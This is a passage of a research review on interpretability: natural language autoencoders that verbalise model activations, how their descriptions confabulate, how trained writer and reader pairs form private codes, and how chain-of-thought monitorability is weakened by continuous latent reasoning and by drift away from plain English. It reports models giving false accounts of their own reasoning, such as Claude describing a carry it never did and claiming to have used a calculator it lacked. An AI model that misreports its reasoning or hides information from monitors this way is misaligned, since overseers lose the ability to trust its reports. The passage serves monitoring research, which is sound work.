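Lek and colleagues prove that the loss also overlooks some kinds of true information. Both h and ĥ have length 1 in the released design, so

‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2 h·ĥ

where h·ĥ is their dot product. Many activations could lead the verbaliser to write the same text z. Let μ(z) be the average of those activations, weighted by how likely each one is given z. The expected loss is then 2 − 2 μ(z)·ĥ. It is smallest when ĥ points in the same direction as μ(z), which gives

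lowest expected loss = 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

If the average is zero, every guess has an expected loss of 2. So the best possible score depends only on the average of the activations compatible with the text.

In their example, an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The text "horizontal" rules out up and down. The table compares it with two other texts.

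| Text | Directions still possible | Their average | Lowest expected loss | Information supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | all four | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 bits |
| "horizontal" | right, left | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 bit |
| "right or up" | right, up | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 | 1 bit |
| "right" | right | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 bits |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" each halve the number of possibilities, but only "right or up" improves the score. A verbaliser that correctly wrote "horizontal" would score no better than one that wrote nothing useful.

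The proof assumes a perfect reconstructor and a verbaliser that has stopped changing. Lek and colleagues do not measure how often real activations cancel out as neatly as left and right do here. The blind spot explains why some true statements go unrewarded, but not, by itself, why the verbaliser writes false ones.

### Rewarding what the average leaves out

Their remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text, and trains it to remove the noise. The noisy copy is

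x = a h + b ε

where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. The text helps if it rules out activations that the noisy copy alone would leave plausible.

Suppose the true activation is (1, 0), the noise is 0.6 times as strong as the signal (b/a = 0.6), and the noisy copy, after dividing by a, is (0.55, 0.5). Without text, right and up are almost equally plausible, and the best estimate is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The text "horizontal" rules out up, so the best estimate becomes about (0.91, 0), with a squared error of 0.01. The reward adds up the errors over many noise levels. In the four-direction example, the reward for "horizontal" is about one bit higher than for an uninformative text, which matches the information the word supplies.

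Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of autoencoder on the same three models. The last column shows how often a judge given only the description correctly answered questions about the source, such as its topic or tense.

| Target model | Training | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
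| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus 8B | standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduced confabulation on every model with little loss of usefulness. The clearest drop was in predicting whether the target would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. That score fell from 73.6 to 69.6 on Apertus and from 74.9 to 72.9 on Qwen, but rose from 82.4 to 84.8 on Gemma.

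Even so, the best of these autoencoders made more unsupported claims than supported ones. Flow-NLA mostly kept confabulation near or below the level seen after the warm start, so much of it existed before any reinforcement. The new reward still favours any wording that helps predict the activation, even if it is false. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between their training runs may account for some of the improvement.

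### Changing one claim at a time

FVE scores a whole description, but readers usually rely on particular claims in it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested 1,517 specific claims made by the released Qwen autoencoder. Each test replaced one claim in a description with a false alternative, left the rest unchanged and ran the reconstructor again. If the reconstruction got clearly worse, the original reconstruction had depended on that claim.

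The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only 2.1% of cases. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10. The score stayed high after paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the reconstructor uses the text, but mainly for its general subject.

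The 2% is a lower bound because the reconstruction test often misses information that is present. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the details also seem to be largely missing from the activations. Probes were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject. Two attempts to train the verbaliser to make claims that the reconstruction depends on raised the training score but did not change the results of the claim-by-claim test.

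Dingeto had more success by changing the target model. He trained a small model, Pythia-160M, to keep chosen content words easy for a probe to read. A new verbaliser then named context words correctly 44% of the time for this model, compared with 6% for an ordinary version. The probe was still more reliable. This approach works only for facts someone has chosen in advance, so it gives up much of the freedom English descriptions are supposed to offer.

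*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether the reconstructor can pick out the right description of an activation from several candidates. The reconstructor turned each candidate into an activation, and the candidate that came closest to the real activation counted as its pick. It picked the right description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. When the alternatives were copies of the right description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it picked correctly 60.2% of the time. With only 35 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

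The size of the errors helps explain the contrast. Even with the original description, the reconstruction is about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one word moves the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees, mostly neither toward nor away from the real activation, so falsifying one claim increases the error by only 0.06 degrees on average. Using the description of another conversation instead increases the error by almost 24 degrees.

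Denamganaï's 60.2% probably understates how well the reconstructor can tell true claims from false ones. The experiment treats the verbaliser's original description as true, but Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the released Qwen autoencoder's claims were either unsupported or contradicted by the source. Many of the edits may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, leaving no true claim for the reconstructor to identify. Dingeto's test avoids this problem because it measures only whether the reconstruction depends on a claim. Together, the two experiments give good reason not to use the reconstruction score as evidence for any single detail, at least in this autoencoder.

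### Where the verbaliser gets its details

A verbaliser is a complete language model with knowledge of its own, so it can produce the names of kings and chronicles even if an activation contains little more than "Korean history". In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied earlier methods of this kind and found that descriptions may often reflect the verbaliser's knowledge more than the target's. The verbaliser also sometimes failed to report what only the target knew. Denamganaï adds that, in the same study, the input text was enough to solve existing tests of such methods without access to the target's activations.

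A natural language autoencoder makes it harder to separate information in the activation from the verbaliser's own knowledge, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the target model and shares its knowledge. In one auditing exercise, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model that had learned about a fictional Oxford study during training. The descriptions sometimes named the study, although the text used to train the autoencoder never mentioned it. The auditors learned something true about the model, but the verbaliser could have supplied the name from its own knowledge when the activation contained only a hint of the study.

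Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the verbaliser has less chance to guess than a model that answers questions about activations, because it receives only a single activation, with no question to suggest an answer. This is a reasonable argument for trusting an unprompted mention more than a prompted one, but the verbaliser still guesses, as the invented names show. Li and colleagues recommend testing with facts that only the target model has learned, for example by training the target further or using models with different knowledge cut-off dates.

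### Identifying a state and explaining it

A verbaliser's description might be wrong about what an activation does even if every claim it makes about the input is correct. Šekrst and Geld made this argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026). They imagine a description that links a state to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and also interprets the state as the model deciding to soften bad news.

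The words are enough to identify the model's internal state, so the reconstructor may not need the interpretation. If it doesn't, deleting the interpretation leaves the score unchanged. Substituting a false interpretation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the reconstruction. As with a probe, researchers have to alter the internal state to find out which interpretation is right. Šekrst and Geld compare this with an earlier experiment in which Claude named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, Claude's answer changed to Sacramento.

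The best reply is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did alter the model's states, using its descriptions to do so. In the carrot couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrot" to "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on both versions and took the difference,

Δ = ĥ(edited text) − ĥ(original text)

They then moved the real activation in that direction:

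h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the next line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

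The edited description contained "mouse", so the change might simply have made the model more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the description of a single token, replacing only "reward" with "penalty", so that even numbers brought a penalty. Moving the activation to match this edit produced more odd numbers than moving it in a random direction. However, the model's original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

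Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a causal connection between the state and the model's choice. They deny that this makes the state a belief about rewards, since a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain answers, could respond to the change in the same way. They also suggest that the difference between the two reconstructions may carry the content of the edit into the model, much as a new sentence in the prompt would. The edit could then change the model's choice even if the original description was wrong. The comparison with a random direction does not rule this out, because a random direction would not carry that content.

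The reply is still stronger than they allow in one respect, because a description led to a correct prediction. It implied that the model would switch to odd numbers if it took even ones to be penalised, and the model did. Swapping Texas for California provides the same kind of evidence. Whether to call the state a belief matters less to someone who only wants to predict the model's behaviour. But the evidence comes from steering, so it supports only the few descriptions that researchers have tested this way. A high reconstruction score does not give the other descriptions the same support.

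Šekrst and Geld propose making such tests routine. A researcher would edit each claim about what a state does and run the reconstructor again. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support the claim, and the researcher marks it as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. The reconstructor makes this fairly easy, but the test only works for claims that predict something observable. It also can't distinguish between two interpretations that predict the same change.

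## Private codes between a trained writer and a trained reader

The verbaliser of a natural language autoencoder can raise its score with any wording the reconstructor can decode, whether or not it is true. If the two models develop a shared convention in which readable text carries information unrelated to its ordinary meaning, they have a private code. Such a code may be harder to notice than the extra information in the decimals of a leaky concept score, because it can consist entirely of ordinary words.

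### How "red" can come to mean "even"

Suppose one program, the writer, gets a card that is red or blue and has an even or odd number on it, with all four combinations equally common. It sends the word "red" or "blue" to another program, the reader, which has to predict whether the number is even or odd. Training rewards both programs when the prediction is right.

If the writer truthfully reports the colour, the reader is right only half the time, because the colour is unrelated to the number. The reader can always be right if the writer instead sends "red" for every even number and "blue" for every odd one.

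| Card | Truthful word | Word under the code | Is the coded word true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, even | red | red | yes |
| red, odd | red | blue | no |
| blue, even | blue | red | no |
| blue, odd | blue | blue | yes |

The coded word gives one bit of information about a card's number and none about its colour, but it still correctly describes the colour of half the cards. Someone who compared a few words with the cards might just think the writer was bad at colours.

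Nobody has to design this code. Let p be the chance that the writer follows the "red for even" convention on a given card, and q the chance that the reader interprets the word that way. Then

chance of a right answer = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

If p and q both start at 0.55, the reader is right 50.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. But whenever one of them is above 1/2, raising the other increases the reward, so training pushes both towards 1. If both start slightly below 1/2, training pushes them towards 0, and the pair learns the opposite code, which works equally well. The formula does not include the colour of the card. Denamganaï traces the general idea to the philosopher David Lewis, who held that the meaning of a signal is just the convention the two sides have settled on.

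A reader that had learned the opposite code would get every answer wrong, so an outside reader can expose a code that the original reader decodes perfectly.

The amount of information a code carries seems to depend on what the task requires. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) trained a sender that saw an eight-bit number and a receiver that saw only some of the bits. In the runs that succeeded, the messages carried little more than the missing bits, although they could have carried all eight. When the receiver saw the whole number, the messages still varied with it, but shuffling them among the inputs did not change performance, so the receiver must not have been using them.

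These agents started without any human language, so all their messages were conventions. Still, the result suggests that a pair has little reason to develop a code if the plain meaning of its words is enough for the task. Plain meaning is unlikely to be enough to reconstruct an activation perfectly, so a verbaliser and reconstructor can nearly always gain from a code.

### Rooftops hidden in a map

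The best-known early case involves pictures. CycleGAN is a method for translating between two kinds of image without matched pairs to learn from. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, used it to train a map generator F, which turns aerial photographs into maps, and a photo generator G, which turns maps into photographs. Training rewarded realistic output and penalised any change to a photograph x after a round trip:

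‖G(F(x)) − x‖

This penalty compares only the start and the end, so it puts no restriction on how the map carries the information.

In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the area as solid grey, but the photo generator restored the dots perfectly. When the researchers increased the map's local contrast, they found fine variation in areas that had looked empty.

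Adding noise to the maps tested whether this variation carried the information. Noise with a typical size of 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to notice, did nearly as much damage to the reconstruction as any amount could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, which changes neighbouring pixels together, did little harm. Most of the information was therefore in the faint variation rather than in the roads and buildings a person would see on the map.

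The two generators had adapted to each other. Chu and colleagues could take almost any map and find an invisible change that made the photo generator produce a photograph of their choice. The change they needed became smaller as training went on, which suggests the photo generator was learning to respond to fainter signals.

The underlying cause is that many photographs correspond to one map. An ordinary map can't record the colour of every roof, but converting it back into the original photograph requires that detail. Chu and colleagues suggest putting the extra detail in a separate channel, so that the generators no longer need to hide it in the map. *StegoGAN* (2024) describes an earlier model that uses an extra variable this way to translate between detailed and simple images. People still couldn't read the extra channel, however.

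### English that drifts

Similar pressure can change a language. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) describes a two-stage method for training agents that talk to each other. The agents first learn to write by predicting the next word of human text, then practise a task together and are rewarded for completing it. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) reports that agents slowly lose both the grammar and the meaning of their original language during the second stage, which researchers call language drift.

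*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) studied drift with a translation game. One agent translates a sentence into English, another translates the English into a third language, and the reward depends on the final translation. The intermediate English should remain an ordinary translation, so departures are easy to measure. When the agents were trained with policy gradients, a common form of reinforcement learning, the English drifted far from an ordinary translation.

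One remedy is to add to the reward a language model's estimate of how likely the text is. This discourages broken grammar, but it would not prevent the card code, because "red" and "blue" are both good English. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) instead uses task rewards to rerank sentences written by a language model. This worked better than other methods when the agents had to communicate with people about pictures. But the choice of sentence can still carry a code. Picking one of 16 natural sentences can convey up to 4 bits about something none of them mentions.

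Lu and colleagues repeatedly copy an agent, train the copy on the task, and have the original imitate a sample of the copy's messages. A new convention survives only if the original picks it up from that sample. In a simple signalling game and a translation game, this method reduced drift and improved task performance. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) proposes training on several tasks. In the card game, the code would hurt performance if a second task required the colour, because one word chosen from two options cannot convey both facts.

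Visual grounding, the remedy named in the 2019 paper's title, addresses meaning more directly by tying words to pictures. But even a check on meaning must outweigh the reward for using the code. Suppose training gives 1 point for each right answer about the cards and deducts c points for each false colour. Truthful writing earns 1/2 on average and the code earns 1 − c/2, so the code still earns more whenever c is below 1.

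### Rewording an autoencoder's descriptions

Researchers can test a natural language autoencoder much as Chu and colleagues tested the maps, by changing the surface of the text and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, reordered their passages and translated them into French. Each change caused only a small drop in the fraction of variance explained, and the drops did not grow during training. Translation replaces nearly every word, so its small effect is good evidence against a code based on English spelling or choice of synonyms. Removing contradictory claims or shortening the text to two or three sentences caused much larger drops, but those changes also remove ordinary information.

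Šekrst and Geld stress that the warm start and the style penalty keep the text in fluent English. Some early runs without a warm start produced garbled text while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably produce hidden codes, though they have not seen this in their later runs.

Denamganaï had an outside model reword descriptions from the released Qwen autoencoder and measured how far the reconstruction moved, with 100% defined as the movement caused by switching to another conversation's description. Across 60 conversations, the median rewrite moved the reconstruction by 2.1%, although Denamganaï had predicted substantial damage.

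However, 5% of the rewrites caused a loss of more than 25%, although a judge model rated their meaning as unchanged. Nothing in the text showed which ones would do this. The outside model's words also did about 7 percentage points more damage than the verbaliser's own alternatives when both replaced the same amount of text (p = 0.041). That difference may understate the effect of any private convention, because both models derive from Qwen2.5-7B and may use language in similar ways.

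Dingeto applied a wider range of changes to a released Qwen autoencoder's descriptions (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.84 |
| paraphrase | 0.75 |
| function words masked | 0.72 |
| synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| words shuffled | 0.32 |
| content words masked | 0.04 |

Shuffling the words also hurt performance more than rewording did in Denamganaï's test, reducing it by 15.2%. Denamganaï infers that any remaining convention concerns word order, but word order matters in ordinary English too. Shuffling "the court overruled the minister" removes the information about who overruled whom, so a reader with no private code would also do worse.

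### Codes in invented stories

To test for codes directly, Dingeto needed to know exactly what each activation could contain, so he trained small language models on stories built from a template with five slots: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. He took each activation after the name, place and object had appeared but before the activity or ending. He gave verbalisers and reconstructors a warm start on correct descriptions, then trained them on these activations.

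Dingeto calls a word grounded if replacing it with another word of the same kind clearly lowers the reconstruction score. The five standard runs covered this scenario and a similar one set in a marketplace, and in all five the pairs came to rely on false words. In the affected slots, the share of grounded words exceeded the share of true words by 30 to 80 percentage points.

The table shows one story. Each number is the drop in score when Dingeto replaced that word, and a word counts as grounded if the drop is above 0.05. The last column comes from a model he trained with a remedy called RECAP.

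| Slot | Correct word | Standard model | RECAP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | Mia | Mia, 0.01 | Mia, 0.33 |
| place | forest | market, 0.10 | forest, 0.32 |
| object | compass | mirror, 0.11 | compass, 0.33 |
| activity (not yet mentioned) | juggle | paint, 0.14 | juggle, 0.00 |
| ending (not yet mentioned) | bead | shell, 0.00 | acorn, 0.00 |

In the standard column, the reconstruction depends on "market", "mirror" and "paint", which are all false, but hardly on "Mia", the only true word. "Paint" is the clearest example because the activation cannot contain the activity. The word can't be a poor reading of it, so it must be conveying something else.

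A false word might still help any competent reader, as a wrong surname can help by resembling the right one. Dingeto therefore trained an independent reader that had never seen the pair's descriptions. With this reader, the share of grounded words in the coded slots fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True words stayed grounded, so the new reader was not simply worse at reading. Readers trained on differently worded sentences, with the slots in another order, gave almost the same results.

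Missing information only partly explains the codes. In the marketplace scenario, probes could recover some values 55 to 72% of the time, but the verbaliser output them correctly only 15 to 26% of the time.

### Training the model to keep facts readable

RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors) changes the model under study instead of the verbaliser or the reconstructor. During training, small linear classifiers read chosen facts from the model's activations, and their errors count towards the model's own loss:

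total loss = next-token loss + w × error of the classifiers

where w sets the importance of readability. In the invented stories, this raised the next-token loss by only 0.001 nats. Fresh probes then recovered the chosen facts perfectly, new verbalisers stated them correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in any of the five runs.

Dingeto argues that codes cannot form because the classifiers read the activation directly, with no text in between. This explains why the classifiers have no code, but not why verbalisers trained later also have none. He had expected that covering only some of the slots would move codes to the others. Instead, codes disappeared entirely in the one scenario and random seed he tried, and he did not establish why. The drops in the table suggest that they disappeared because telling the truth had become the best way to earn the reward. In the RECAP model,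 each true word about the chosen facts was worth about 0.33, far more than any coded word in the standard model.

The remedy was less complete on Pythia-160M, where only 44% of the words the verbaliser stated about the passage were true. At the lowest threshold, a drop of 0.02, 78% of the words were grounded, so at least a third were both grounded and false, compared with at least 42% without RECAP. At a threshold of 0.10, these minimums fell to 3% with RECAP and 9% without it, so most of the grounded false words had only small effects.

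Keeping 64 chosen words readable raised Pythia's loss by about 0.010 nats, too little to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the increase was 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by 13 to 18%. The words also become less readable if further training omits the classifiers. After 250 steps without them, a fresh probe's accuracy at identifying which of the 64 words had occurred eight tokens earlier fell from 99% to 32%. Using the classifiers at every tenth step kept accuracy at 89%.

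### What a paraphrase test can miss

The released autoencoders tolerate rewording, while the synthetic pairs clearly developed codes. These results are compatible because a private code can depend on what the text claims as well as on its wording. If someone changes "red" to "crimson" in the card game, a reader that understands English will still answer "even". A paraphrase test would not detect the code, although the word is unrelated to the card's colour. Similarly, changing "market" to "bazaar" in the invented story might preserve most of the code. Denamganaï's result is good evidence that the Qwen pair does not depend heavily on particular wording, but it cannot rule out a convention about which false claims to make.

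The synthetic set-up also favoured such a convention. Its verbalisers had to fill the activity and ending slots but had no true information to put in them. Each slot had eight possible words, so the two together gave the pair 6 bits to use for anything. An autoencoder for ordinary text may gain less from a code, because it can write several paragraphs about the general subject, which accounts for much of the reconstruction. The warm start cannot fully explain the difference, since the synthetic pairs had one too.

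The autoencoder that Zhang and Turner trained on false summaries is harder to classify. Its false claims might carry hidden signals about the passage, as in experiments where a model picked up another model's favourite animal from its preferences among numbers. But Zhang and Turner cite earlier work in which deleting a description's final paragraph, which was about the last token, ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other paragraphs hardly mattered. Even the false summaries usually got that token right, which may be enough to explain the autoencoder's high score without a code.

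Dingeto's replacement test on the released Qwen autoencoder found that few specific claims affected the reconstruction individually. A strong code in single words is therefore unlikely there, but the test could miss a code spread thinly over many claims. A reader trained independently of the writer could reveal such a code. Denamganaï describes an experiment by Audrey Anurin that comes close to this, in which one model's reconstructor read descriptions from another model's verbaliser. The descriptions remained usable, but the loss was equivalent to undoing roughly 20 to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Some of that loss might come from private codes and some from differences between the two models' activations. Training a new reconstructor for the same model, without showing it the original pair's descriptions, would rule out differences between models as an explanation.

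## Reasoning that has to pass through words

A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, in what is called a chain of thought, also uses that text as input. The imposed vocabulary here is the model's own list of tokens, because each step of the written reasoning has to end in one of them. People can read the tokens too, so developers use the text to see what a model is doing.

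### What a written step passes on

At each step, the model turns its last activation, which can contain thousands of numbers, into a score for every token and picks one token. The next step starts from the stored vector for that token. If the model gives "left" a probability of 60% and "right" 40%, and then writes "left", the next step starts from the same vector as if the probability of "left" had been 99%.

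A transformer stores internal states for the question and for every token written so far, and its attention heads can read them at each new step. The text is therefore not a strict bottleneck, because later steps can use information that was never written down. Suppose someone asks whether 91 is prime, and the model works out that 7 × 13 = 91 while it processes the question. It might write "Let me check some small divisors" and still take the answer from the stored states.

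Anyone with the model, the question and the text could recompute those states, so they add no information in the sense of the earlier formulas. But they contain the results of calculations that a reader of the text has not made. The chain of thought is therefore only a partial bottleneck, much like a concept bottleneck model with a side channel.

The text limits how many calculations can follow one another. Whatever layer 10 computes for one token is available to layer 11 at later tokens, but not to layer 1. If a calculation has more successive steps than the layers can perform in one pass, an intermediate result has to return to the first layer, and it can only do so through the written token. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes a proposal that developers report their models' "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest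 computation a model can do without readable steps in between. A model with a smaller opaque serial depth has to do more of a hard problem in text.

### Feeding the vector back

In 2024, researchers at Meta tried leaving out the words. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, presented Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), which uses the last activation h as the next input instead of picking a token:

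written step: next input = stored vector of the token picked using h

continuous step: next input = h

"Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space" started with GPT-2 and ordinary written solutions. In stages, it replaced the first written step of each solution with continuous vectors, then the first two, and so on. Training counted errors only in the remaining text, so the vectors did not have to restate the words they replaced, only help predict the text that followed.

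On GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, continuous steps gave 34.1% correct answers, compared with 42.9% for written steps. Continuous steps did much better on ProsQA, with 97.0% correct compared with 77.5%. ProsQA gives the model statements such as "every dax is a wug" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. The statements form a network with many dead ends, and a model that writes out its steps has to choose a branch before it knows where the branch leads.

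### Several paths in one vector

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked out how a continuous step could avoid that choice. (Their "superposition" means several candidate paths in one vector, not several concepts sharing a neuron.) Suppose a network has links from A to B, A to C, B to D, C to E, and F to G, and the question is whether A leads to E or to G. Each place has its own direction u of length 1, at right angles to all the others. After c steps, the vector is

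t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v

where the sum runs over V_c, the set of places within c links of A, and |V_c| is the number of places in it.

| Step | Places in the vector | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 |

The model then compares the vector with the two possible answers. The vector's dot product is 0.45 with E and 0 with G, so the answer is E.

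When the model writes its next step from A, it has to choose either B or C. If it writes B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back for C. It could list every option instead, but it would need a token for each.

Two layers are enough for the continuous version. The first copies the two ends of each link onto the token that marks the link. The second finds the links that start from places represented in the current vector and adds their destinations to that vector. A feedforward block then removes faint traces of other places and makes the remaining weights equal.

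Zhu and colleagues prove that this takes D steps, where D is the greatest distance between two places in the network. For a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes out its steps, the best known result needs on the order of n² steps for n places. With 100 places and a D of 10, that is 10 steps compared with roughly 10,000. The gap may be smaller, because Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a shorter written method exists. Their construction needs more dimensions as the number of possible places grows, so a vector of fixed size can't hold an unlimited number of paths cleanly.

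The researchers also trained small models from scratch on ProsQA questions that take three or four steps, where guessing gets 50%. A two-layer model got almost every question right with continuous steps, but only about 75% with written steps, no better than with no steps. A 12-layer model with written steps got 83%. The written solutions in the training data showed only the correct path, so the models that wrote out their steps had no examples of backtracking from a wrong path, which may explain part of the difference.

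The continuous model searched in parallel, at least at first. At the first step, its attention scores averaged 2.12 for links from places it had already reached and 0.04 for other links. By the fourth step, the search had narrowed mostly to one path. Links on the correct route scored 2.23, while the two earlier averages were now 0.29 and 0.12.

### Whether trained models use the extra room

Coconut's high score on ProsQA is weaker evidence for parallel search than it first seemed. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) repeated the experiment with four language models pretrained on ordinary text, then removed the continuous steps and asked for the answer immediately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

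| Model | Written steps | Continuous steps | Continuous steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 85.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2 (135 million) | 72.7 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2 (360 million) | 85.0 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2 (1.7 billion) | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The continuous steps added one point at most. When the researchers read GPT-2's vectors with the logit lens, the final answer ranked highest from the first step on. The model had learned to find the answer while processing the question, and then copied it through the remaining steps. Its advantage over written reasoning must come from what it learned during the staged training, not from computation in the vectors when it answers.

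Models that the researchers trained from scratch behaved differently. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with its continuous steps and 13.8% without them. Its vectors gave weight to both the correct next step and the alternatives. Widening the vectors helped these models much more than adding layers, as one would expect if each path needs its own space in the vector.

Another method, Soft Thinking, needs no training and feeds the model a weighted average of token vectors, such as 0.6 × "left" + 0.4 × "right". In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced single mixtures with their most likely token and found that the activations hardly changed, with an average similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. But the mixtures had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats, about the same as a 96-to-4 split between two tokens. Most of them were already nearly a single token,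 so the test is weak evidence of how the model would handle an even split.

More continuous steps do not necessarily help. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that Coconut scored 32.65% with either 6 or 21 steps, but its speed advantage fell from 3.14 times with 6 steps to 1.38 times with 21.

Davies and Bearman write that no leading released model is confirmed to reason in continuous vectors. According to press reports they cite, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a "looped transformer", which runs layers repeatedly before it writes a token. Such a model still writes a chain of thought but can do longer calculations between tokens. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reports.

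GPT-6 Astra depends less on written reasoning than earlier models did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the set of tasks it can do without any written reasoning as "greatly expanded", including tasks where it must answer immediately with a number and so has no room to reason elsewhere in the output. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can do this way may be about ten times longer than before, measured by how long they take people. OpenAI does not currently plan to offer a mode without reasoning.

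### Carrying the one

Clear reasoning text can also describe something that did not happen. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One route estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was Claude's answer.

When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They traced that conversation as well and found the same two routes. "Carried the 1" had a shifted meaning, since it reflected how people usually explain addition instead of what Claude had done. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition through different processes. It learns the explanations from its training text, where people describe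 the method they were taught at school.

Claude gave this account after its answer, so it was not a chain of thought. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, it could have used those digits in later steps, and the same words might have been true. But working written before the answer can still be false. In one such case, the researchers found that Claude really did compute the square root it wrote about. In another, it claimed to have used a calculator to find the cosine of 23,423, but it had no calculator, and the trace suggests that it guessed.

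### Text that drifts from ordinary English

Developers train reasoning models largely with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The reward does not depend on whether people can read the reasoning, so its wording can drift away from ordinary language, much as it did between the translation agents described earlier. Davies and Bearman cite a 2025 study in which Schoen and colleagues saw leading reasoning models depart from standard English and use tokens in ways people would find unnatural. More recently, OpenAI published "plain-language interpretations" beside the reasoning of some misbehaving agents, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original.

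The system card for Astra contains raw samples from three OpenAI models. In one, GPT-5.5 Thinking writes "Need comply. But analysis can be minimal." The samples come from a test with odd instructions, such as alternating capital and small letters, so they may not be typical. But the instructions did not ask for clipped grammar, which a person can still follow without much trouble.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured how much a weaker reader can get from the text, because isolated examples can't show how readable it is in general. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning by having 12 open models solve the same competition maths problems, graduate-level science questions and law-school logic puzzles. They then gave two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, openings of many different lengths from each piece and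 had them finish the problem. The main score is the small models' average accuracy over all lengths. To keep the comparison fair, it covers only problems that all 12 models had solved.

The table shows eight of the 12 models. A rank of 1 is best.

| Model | Its own accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
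| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
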